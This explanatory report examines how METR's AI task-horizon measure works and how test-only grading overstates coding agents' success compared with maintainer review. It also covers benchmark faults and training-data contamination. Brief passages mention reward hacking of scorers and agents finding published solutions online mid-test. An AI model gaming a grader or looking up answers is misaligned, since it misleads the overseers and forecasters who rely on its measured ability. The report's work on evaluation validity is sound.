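# How Test-Only Scoring Inflates AI Task Horizons and Forecasts of Software Automation

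## What is a task horizon, and how does it become a forecast?

A task horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% task horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and people now use that trend to forecast the automation of software engineering and AI research. A program checks whether the agent succeeded, but people who review the same kind of work often accept less of it. How much this affects the forecasts depends on how the measure works.

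### How tests grade a code change

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. The code usually sits in a repository, a shared store that also keeps the history of every change. Someone who wants to alter a public project opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer of the project reviews and may merge. The maintainer cares whether the change works, but also whether it is readable and fits the rest of the code.

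Projects also keep unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Tests run quickly and don't require a person to read the code, which makes them attractive for grading thousands of attempts.

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind, consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects such as django and matplotlib. Each issue has a golden patch, which is the human-written change that the maintainers merged, and a set of tests that came with it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the patch, but not the new tests. A grading program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's version of the code. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the golden patch and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue.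 The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

Suppose an issue reports that a calendar function crashes on 29 February. A fail-to-pass test calls the function with that date, and the pass-to-pass tests call it with ordinary dates. An agent could copy the whole function, add a special case for leap days and leave two near-identical versions in the code. The patch would pass the tests, but a maintainer might well send it back because of the duplication. Test-only scoring means grading a code change solely by its tests. METR calls the wider class algorithmic scoring, which also includes tasks where a program measures, for example, how fast the agent's code runs.

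### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which take 1 to 30 seconds. The shortest tasks are trivial, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Each task comes with an automatic scorer.

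The authors then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. These professionals made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, excluding failed ones. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks there was no usable time, so researchers estimated the length.

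Next came the agents, at about eight runs per task, each of which counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, and there the authors set a threshold that represents human performance. They then fitted a logistic curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, p is the agent's probability of success, and σ is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit chooses h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon. The slope β controls how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers, as METR set out in a March 2026 analysis of its own modelling choices:

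horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% this comes to h · (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 goes exactly through these points. When β = 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so they are 4 to 1 (80%) for a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) for an eight-hour task. The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The curve also predicts success rates for untested task lengths, such as 33% (odds of 1 to 2) for a four-hour task.

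If the agent then improves only on the eight-hour tasks, raising its success rate from 20% to 35%, a curve refitted with equal weight on each point is flatter. The 50% horizon rises to about 2.8 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to about 24, even though the agent did not get worse at any task. METR (2026) lists this as a known limitation: two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days compared with every 207 days for the 50% horizons.

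The resulting number describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

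### From a curve to a date

To turn the horizons into a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

To get a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon, counts the doublings needed to reach it and multiplies by the doubling time:

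waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The forecast's target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The target is 91 times longer, which is 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take 3.7 years, until around the end of 2028. The published central estimate was later, mid-2029, because it extrapolates from the fitted trend line, and o3 was above that line. Fitting only models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days, and the same 6.5 doublings would then end in late 2027.

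Extending the line also assumes that growth stays exponential. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit newer measurements about equally well and give very different forecasts.

A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

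### How the estimates moved

Estimates of the doubling time have come down since the 2025 paper. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, down from 185 for 2024. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the old suite. It published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, the update estimates a time horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. In the same update, models still fell short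 of people on work that needs judgment.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days |
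| METR's November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

Part of the change in doubling time comes from the tasks rather than the models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Both suites show acceleration, with a shorter doubling time when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2023, but the exact size of the acceleration depends on the suite. A difference of a few weeks between two entries in the table means little.

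### Few long tasks, wide intervals

Horizon estimates become imprecise when a model can solve many of the longest tasks in the suite, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest task in the suite takes a person no more than 30 hours, so the top of that interval is more than twice the length of anything METR had tested. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks of over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because the model reliably fails so few long tasks, the data hardly constrain where its success curve falls to 50%. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

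In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, used the trend to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration and put her median at 24 hours and her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March she considered this forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November is close to her 80th percentile from January, although it comes from an updated suite with longer tasks.

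The estimate for Opus 4.6 also moves with small changes in method. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. In another experiment, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon to nine hours, because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but the horizons stay within the published intervals.

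Those intervals do not include the uncertainty in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Estimates matter most for the longest tasks, since METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded lengths are also the most likely to be too high, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

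A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own internal pull requests to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

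Uncertainty in human times affects the horizons used in forecasts much more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

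If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast date by a little over four months at the November 2026 pace, or by about eight months at the pace of the 2025 paper. An error that varies with task length is more serious, because early models' horizons rest on short tasks and recent models' on long ones. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

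### Where the scoring rule enters

The trend line is fitted to the models' horizons without any further scoring, so a change in the scoring rule can change the doubling time only if it affects some models' horizons more than others.

Scoring affects the data before METR fits the curve. Nguyen and Fithian describe a setup in which people and agents receive the same instructions and are scored the same way. For people, the scorer determines which attempts count as successes, and so whose times go into t. For agents, it determines the passes and fails that METR uses to fit the curve. METR also has people review runs it suspects of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method, and they can change the result. That review is meant to catch cheating, so an honest but clumsy solution that satisfies the scorer still counts as a full success.

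Replacing the scorer with a maintainer's judgment would therefore have two opposing effects on the horizon. Agents would pass less often, which lowers h. But people would probably need longer to write something a maintainer would merge than something that merely passes the tests. That would raise the task's t, so an agent that still succeeded would get credit for a longer task. An evaluator who regrades only the agents' work and keeps the old human times captures the fall in h without the offsetting rise in t. Researchers have measured only the fall on the agents' side, which METR calls substantial.

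## How far do success rates fall when people review the code?

METR has twice measured how much success rates drop when people review code changes that automated tests have also graded. In August 2025, its researchers reviewed 15 changes by one model and found none that a maintainer could merge as is. In a larger study published in March 2026, maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. The success rate by human review was 24 percentage points lower than the success rate by tests, even after correcting for the reviewers' inconsistency. The review gap is this difference between the two rates on the same tasks.

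### August 2025: one model, 18 issues

METR's *Research Update* used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of general-purpose JavaScript functions with about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. An earlier METR experiment had recorded how long experienced developers took to complete each issue. The times ranged from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours. METR chose issues whose original pull request included unit tests, starting with the shortest.

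The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in February 2025, running in a basic scaffold (software that lets a model read and edit files and run commands). For each issue, it got a working copy of the project from just before the human fix. METR told it to implement the issue, test the result, run any formatting checks the project had, and open a pull request. It never saw the tests from the original pull request. It had internet access, and METR discarded several runs in which it found the human solution on GitHub.

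The agent passed the original tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. That is roughly the rate to expect from its task horizon, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's main suite and these issues took people a little longer. Under test-only scoring, the issues therefore look no harder than METR's usual tasks of the same length.

The researchers next picked one run at random for each of the 18 issues and reviewed 15 of those runs by hand. They did not have time to review the other three. They checked each change for five kinds of problem and asked whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. All 15 changes had at least three of the five kinds of problem, so none was mergeable.

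The 38% and the zero come from different sets of runs. Of the 15 changes reviewed, four (27%) had passed the tests and none passed review. With samples this small, the true rates of mergeable changes could be well above zero. If one in five of the agent's changes were mergeable, a sample of 15 would still contain none about 4% of the time. If half of its test-passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

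| Problem found in review | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

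(Linting is an automatic check for style errors and likely mistakes.) Apart from core functionality, the changes that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed, but the last column covers only four changes, so each one counts for 25 percentage points. One of the four also had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed.

METR estimated how long a person would need to make each change mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that passed, with a minimum of 15. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average, so fixing a passing change would take about a third as long as doing the job by hand. The researchers made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without input from the projects' own developers. If the estimates are about right, the agent had done most of the work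 on those four issues, which a score of zero doesn't reflect.

### A change that passed 26 tests and still needed work

One stdlib-js issue is a request for a function that slices a string by grapheme clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. A family emoji, for example, can consist of four people joined by invisible characters, and JavaScript's built-in slicing can cut it in the middle. The new function takes a string, a start position and an end position. Given a string of three emoji (a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand) and the positions 1 and 2, it must return the pizza, because counting starts at zero and the end position is excluded.

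The human developer's version counts the clusters with a function already in the library, then goes through the string and copies the clusters between the two positions. The agent's version first checks the type of each argument, which METR considered redundant. It then uses a helper function that the agent wrote to list every boundary between clusters, and cuts the string at the two boundaries it needs.

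The agent's code passed all 26 of the human developer's test cases, which include empty strings, negative positions, and text in Hindi and Chinese. The reviewer judged it functionally identical to the developer's version but still found four of the five problems in the agent's pull request. The code was wordy and ignored the library's existing counting function, and the pull request had formatting errors and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The estimated repair time was 15 minutes. These problems wouldn't affect someone who only wanted to slice a string, but a second piece of code for finding the same boundaries adds to the work of maintaining a library of 8 million lines.

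Some of the differences the reviewer found were not clearly faults. In another stdlib-js issue, the task was to write a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. The agent's version skipped empty slots and returned the array, while the human version did neither. The tests didn't check these behaviours, the issue didn't specify them, and the reviewer was unsure which version was right. The reviewer passed the core functionality but rejected the change for its tests, documentation and formatting.

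### March 2026: maintainers review five models

The August study covered one model and few code changes, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, March 2026) improved on all three. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

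The code came from existing benchmark runs by the research group Epoch AI. The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original mid-2024 version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included as a secondary check on how often tests reject valid work. METR assumed that maintainers would reject all other patches that failed the tests, so human review could only lower a model's score.

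METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patch much as they would a real pull request. They accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated from 0 to 100% how close it was to being mergeable. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a change that the project had merged. They also saw several models' attempts at the same issue, spread over separate rounds. The researchers checked whether this made the maintainers harsher or more lenient in later rounds, and found no sign that it did.

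### The golden baseline

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, the researchers randomly selected 47 golden patches (changes that had already been merged), about half of those available, and mixed them in with the other patches under review. The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches.

A model that wrote patches as good as the human ones would therefore score about 68% in this study. METR calls this rate the golden baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores need no such correction because every human patch passes the tests.

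The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points after it (standard error 2.7). These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or nearly six in ten after adjustment. METR summarizes this as roughly half of the test-passing patches not being accepted. In an appendix, it converts the success rates into task horizons, which makes the difference look much larger.

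Dividing by the baseline assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and it ignores bad patches that they accept. The baseline is also uncertain. A sample of 47 is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the published standard errors leave this uncertainty out. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a 54% baseline and 29 points with an 80% baseline. The gap could also be somewhat too large if the maintainers recognised some of the golden patches and accepted them for that reason. The true baseline would then be below 68%, and the models' acceptance rates should have been adjusted upward by more.

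The progress ratings provide a check that depends less on the baseline. Maintainers rated about 85% of the golden patches at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change, so most of their disagreements with past decisions were about finishing touches. METR recounted the AI patches by this looser standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The unadjusted gap between this success rate and the test pass rate was still 23.8 points, meaning that nearly a quarter of all attempts passed the tests but were rated no more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

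All three projects had a gap, but its size varied a good deal:

| Project | Number of maintainers | Adjusted gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

Because pytest had only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether the project has higher standards or the reviewer was unusually strict. The average gap of 24 points could therefore have been quite different with another small group of maintainers, though a gap of zero looks very unlikely.

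### Why maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else in the project, or did not properly fix the issue. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality faults in its test-passing patches. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches had poor code quality as their only main fault. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

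Part of the review gap would remain even for a user who doesn't care about style. Someone who needs a script to run once can live with clumsy code, and an agent might tidy it up if asked. But a patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks another feature is a failure by almost any standard, and such patches had passed the tests.

The maintainers in March were also more forgiving than the researchers in August, who had accepted none of the four test-passing changes. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the March sample and more than 500 in the August sample, so the agent had many more chances to fall short in August. The August researchers also failed any change that lacked adequate tests, while the March maintainers ignored missing tests. That rule alone can't explain the August result, because all four changes had at least two other problems. METR warns against a strict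 comparison of the two studies.

### Do the study conditions explain the gap?

Professional developers usually revise a pull request after reading the reviewer's comments. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so a rejection in these studies doesn't mean the agent would never have produced an acceptable patch. METR agrees, and says that it is not comparing AI with people under equal conditions. Comparing two ways of grading the same patch is still fair, because the benchmark scores that people extrapolate also come from single attempts. The comparison doesn't show how long it takes to turn a rejected patch into an accepted one, though the 26 minutes from August is a first, rough estimate. METR proposes a study that would measure how long agents and people each take to reach a finished patch.

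The maintainers in March also worked without continuous integration, the software that runs a project's tests and style checks on every new pull request. It could not run on the old versions of the code. The researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which made up for the missing test results but not for the style checks. A contributor would normally fix a failed style check before a maintainer looked at the code, but the agents had no chance to do so. The maintainers reviewed the golden patches without continuous integration too, but those patches had presumably met the projects' checks when they were first merged, so the baseline probably corrects for only part of the agents' disadvantage.

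The agents had not been told to include proper tests, so METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which also worked in the agents' favour. Projects of this kind usually require tests. In August, all four changes that passed the human-written tests had too few tests of their own. The March maintainers would probably have accepted fewer patches under their normal rules.

METR thinks better prompting, and more work on getting the best out of the agent, could probably resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. The August study gives this idea mixed support. Its researchers spent only a few hours refining the instructions, which did not mention project documentation, and documentation problems were among the most common. But the instructions did tell the agent to run the project's formatting checks, and 11 of the 15 changes still had formatting,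 linting or typing errors. Each problem may be easy to fix on its own, as METR points out, but a change must be free of all of them to be mergeable.

The results are harder to generalize. On the 95 issues in the March sample, the models passed the tests about as often as on the full benchmark, so the issues don't seem unusually hard, but the four maintainers may not be typical. All five projects in the two studies are well-established public ones, where many people have to read and extend each other's code. METR notes that a lot of software has lower standards for documentation, formatting and tests, and that agents may do better there.

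Maintainers may also relax some of their standards if agents come to write and review most of a project's code. In August, METR considered a version of this, in which tidy code might matter less to AI systems because they type faster and hold more in memory than people do. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because good documentation and clean structure seem generally useful as a project grows.

METR concludes that someone who reads a SWE-bench score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further prompting or human feedback. It does not claim that agents are incapable of passing a maintainer's review, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

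### What is known about 2026 models

The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The closest evidence on those newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents, but it built the benchmark around the same question METR asked.

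For FrontierCode, maintainers write down in advance what a patch would need for them to merge it, rather than reviewing each patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects produced 150 tasks this way, spending over 40 hours on each. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the points.

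The grading program uses ordinary tests to check whether the patch works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how much it may change, and a language model judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. The agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style along with the task, so a low score is harder to blame on missing instructions than in METR's studies.

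One task, from a C++ project, is to send every warning message through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The screen output is the same either way. But if someone later changed the function, for instance to send warnings to a file, the change would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

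In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 tightened the rules on internet use, so a run now scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, a harder edition, came out in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Newer models did better than Opus 4.8 had, but none came close to a full score on either version.

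| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Drop from 1.1 to 2.0, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

So leading models of late 2026 still often fall short of what maintainers ask for, at least on tasks that Cognition built to be difficult. These scores understate how often a patch clears every blocker, because such a patch can still lose points on lesser criteria. The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits repeatedly found edge cases that the merged code didn't handle. METR's maintainers similarly rejected about a third of the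 golden patches, which had also been merged.

FrontierCode's scores cannot be used to calculate how far these models' success rates fall when people review the code, because they combine failures that ordinary tests would catch with failures that only a reader of the code would notice. The share of each determines how much a test-only score would overstate success.

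## What else makes a test-based score too high or too low?

Test scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to a maintainer's standards. Some tests reject correct code, which makes the score too low. The score may also be too high because tests accept wrong code, or because the agent cheated or had seen the solution before. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of such errors, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

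### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of unfair tests. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

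In 49 problems, the tests require one specific implementation. One of these problems is to make the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The problem description doesn't include that name, so the tests crash on a correct solution that uses another one.

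In another 26 problems, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. For example, a developer of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three issues with one function in a single pull request. The benchmark gives the agent only one of the three issues but tests for all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the issue they were given and fail the tests for the other two. The last seven had miscellaneous faults.

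The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement to show. The share of faulty problems may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's problems.

Brand and Denain (2025) made an earlier, lower estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI. Of the 85 problems that none of five leading agents had solved, they checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they considered relatively low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

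In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, also graded by tests. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken* describes a similar pattern in the company's own work on the benchmark, where tests rejected working patches that solved the task differently from the official fix.

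Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and on others a model may have guessed what the tests checked for.

### Why METR found fewer wrong rejections

METR's March 2026 review included 31 test-failing patches across 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of those issues (3.7%). This figure and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

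OpenAI deliberately looked for faulty tests where they were likely to be, among problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's patches, which came from a pilot and a later check, were not a random sample, but METR had not picked them for their difficulty. It is therefore fairer to compare METR's result with the 16% of the whole benchmark that OpenAI showed to be faulty. With only 27 issues, METR's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 19%.

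The reviewers' questions also differed, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether a problem's tests or description were unfair to correct solutions in general, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch. An agent can write a bad patch for a problem with unfair tests, and a maintainer would reject it too. A patch can also do exactly what the issue asks but be too clumsy to merge. Both cases count towards OpenAI's figure but not METR's.

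Neither audit covers the tasks METR uses to measure task horizons. Those tasks have a partial safeguard because people attempt them under the same scoring as the agents, and a task that someone passes can't be impossible. The safeguard is weakest for the longest tasks, few of which have human timings.

### Tests that accept wrong code

A test can only catch the mistakes it checks for, so an incomplete fix can pass when the tests are weak. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

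OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, and a problem with weak tests tends to look solved. The 59.4% is therefore mostly evidence about tests that are too strict.

SWE-bench Verified also runs only the tests in the files that the original developer changed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' full test suites and found that some passing patches had broken other features. More tests would catch some of these errors, but Brand and Denain warn that extra tests can accept only the original solution, and so reject other correct code.

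Weak tests account for part of the review gap. When METR's maintainers rejected a test-passing patch because it didn't fix the issue or broke something else, they caught a failure that the tests had missed. A forecaster who lowers a score for the review gap and then again for weak tests would count some of the same failures twice.

### Solutions the model has already seen

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to this because its 12 projects are public and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier. An agent with internet access can also look up the solution during the test, as happened in METR's August 2025 study.

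OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for about 6 percentage points of the score, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). GPT-5.2 may not have solved all 31 from memory, since a good programmer could guess some of the missing details.

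To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns per problem to draw out anything the other model had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the result shows that contamination is widespread among models but not how many points it adds to their scores. The same method turned up fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro.

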